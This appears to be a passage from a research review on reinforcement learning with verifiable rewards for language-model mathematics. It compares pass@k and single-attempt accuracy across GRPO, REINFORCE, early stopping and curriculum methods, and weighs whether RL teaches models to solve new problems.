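The trained model was about as accurate as the base model with a perfect selector choosing between two samples. Best-of-2 with a checker would therefore reach about the same accuracy, with a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats per prompt (own calculation). But the trained model needs no checker in use, and a developer without a checker could not reproduce the base model's figures for larger k.

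The more common algorithms lost more at large k. REINFORCE lowered pass@256 by 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On MATH-500, the model trained with GRPO was ahead with four samples but behind with eight. Small differences on AIME 2025 mean little because it has only 30 problems. For example, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems (own calculation).

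Chen and colleagues argue that most of the damage comes from training for too long on problems the model can already solve. By the end, the model solved 64.3% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, compared with 16.0% at the start. Further training on these problems adds almost nothing to pass@256 but keeps narrowing the range of solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

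Stopping early avoided much of the loss. After five passes with W-RF, pass@256 was 96.6% on MATH-500, 77.4% on OlympiadBench and 79.4% on MinervaMath, and single-attempt accuracy was at most 3 percentage points lower than after 20 passes. The paper's own method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks but lost some single-attempt accuracy.

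Part of the gain from training may also come from the model learning where to put its answer. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right. This looser rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so under a stricter rule, RL's measured gain would have included this improvement in formatting.

### Does reinforcement learning solve new problems?

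The tilt never lowers the success rate on a problem, so it cannot lower pass@k for any k (own derivation). The decline that Yue and colleagues found must therefore come from how training approximates the tilt. Training may still have made real progress on some problems, since pass@256 combines problems gained with problems lost.

Chen and colleagues separated the two by tracking the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. Unlike GRPO, their algorithm gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so a group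 of only wrong answers still affects training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how training on solvable problems can enable a model to solve harder ones. If practice on easier problems raises the reliability of each step in a ten-step solution from 30% to 80%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 6 in a million to 11% (own calculation). The trained model has learned no new kind of step, so whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

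Liu takes the opposite view, that RLVR can only trade success on some problems for success on others. The proof assumes that each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, and that training changes how often the model uses a strategy but never how well it works. The second assumption rules out the improvement in individual steps that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes. The first can also fail: in one of Liu's examples, moving probability from two specialised strategies to one that works nearly everywhere raises average accuracy without lowering the success rate on any problem. The theorem is more useful for explaining why accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions than as a general limit on RL.

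The size of the decline also varies between studies. Cai and colleagues trained five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on competition mathematics and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 percentage points. They then tried a three-round curriculum. In each round, they used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and continued with RL. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. The worked solutions supplied successes that RL could then reinforce, so the gain came from combining the two, not from RL alone.
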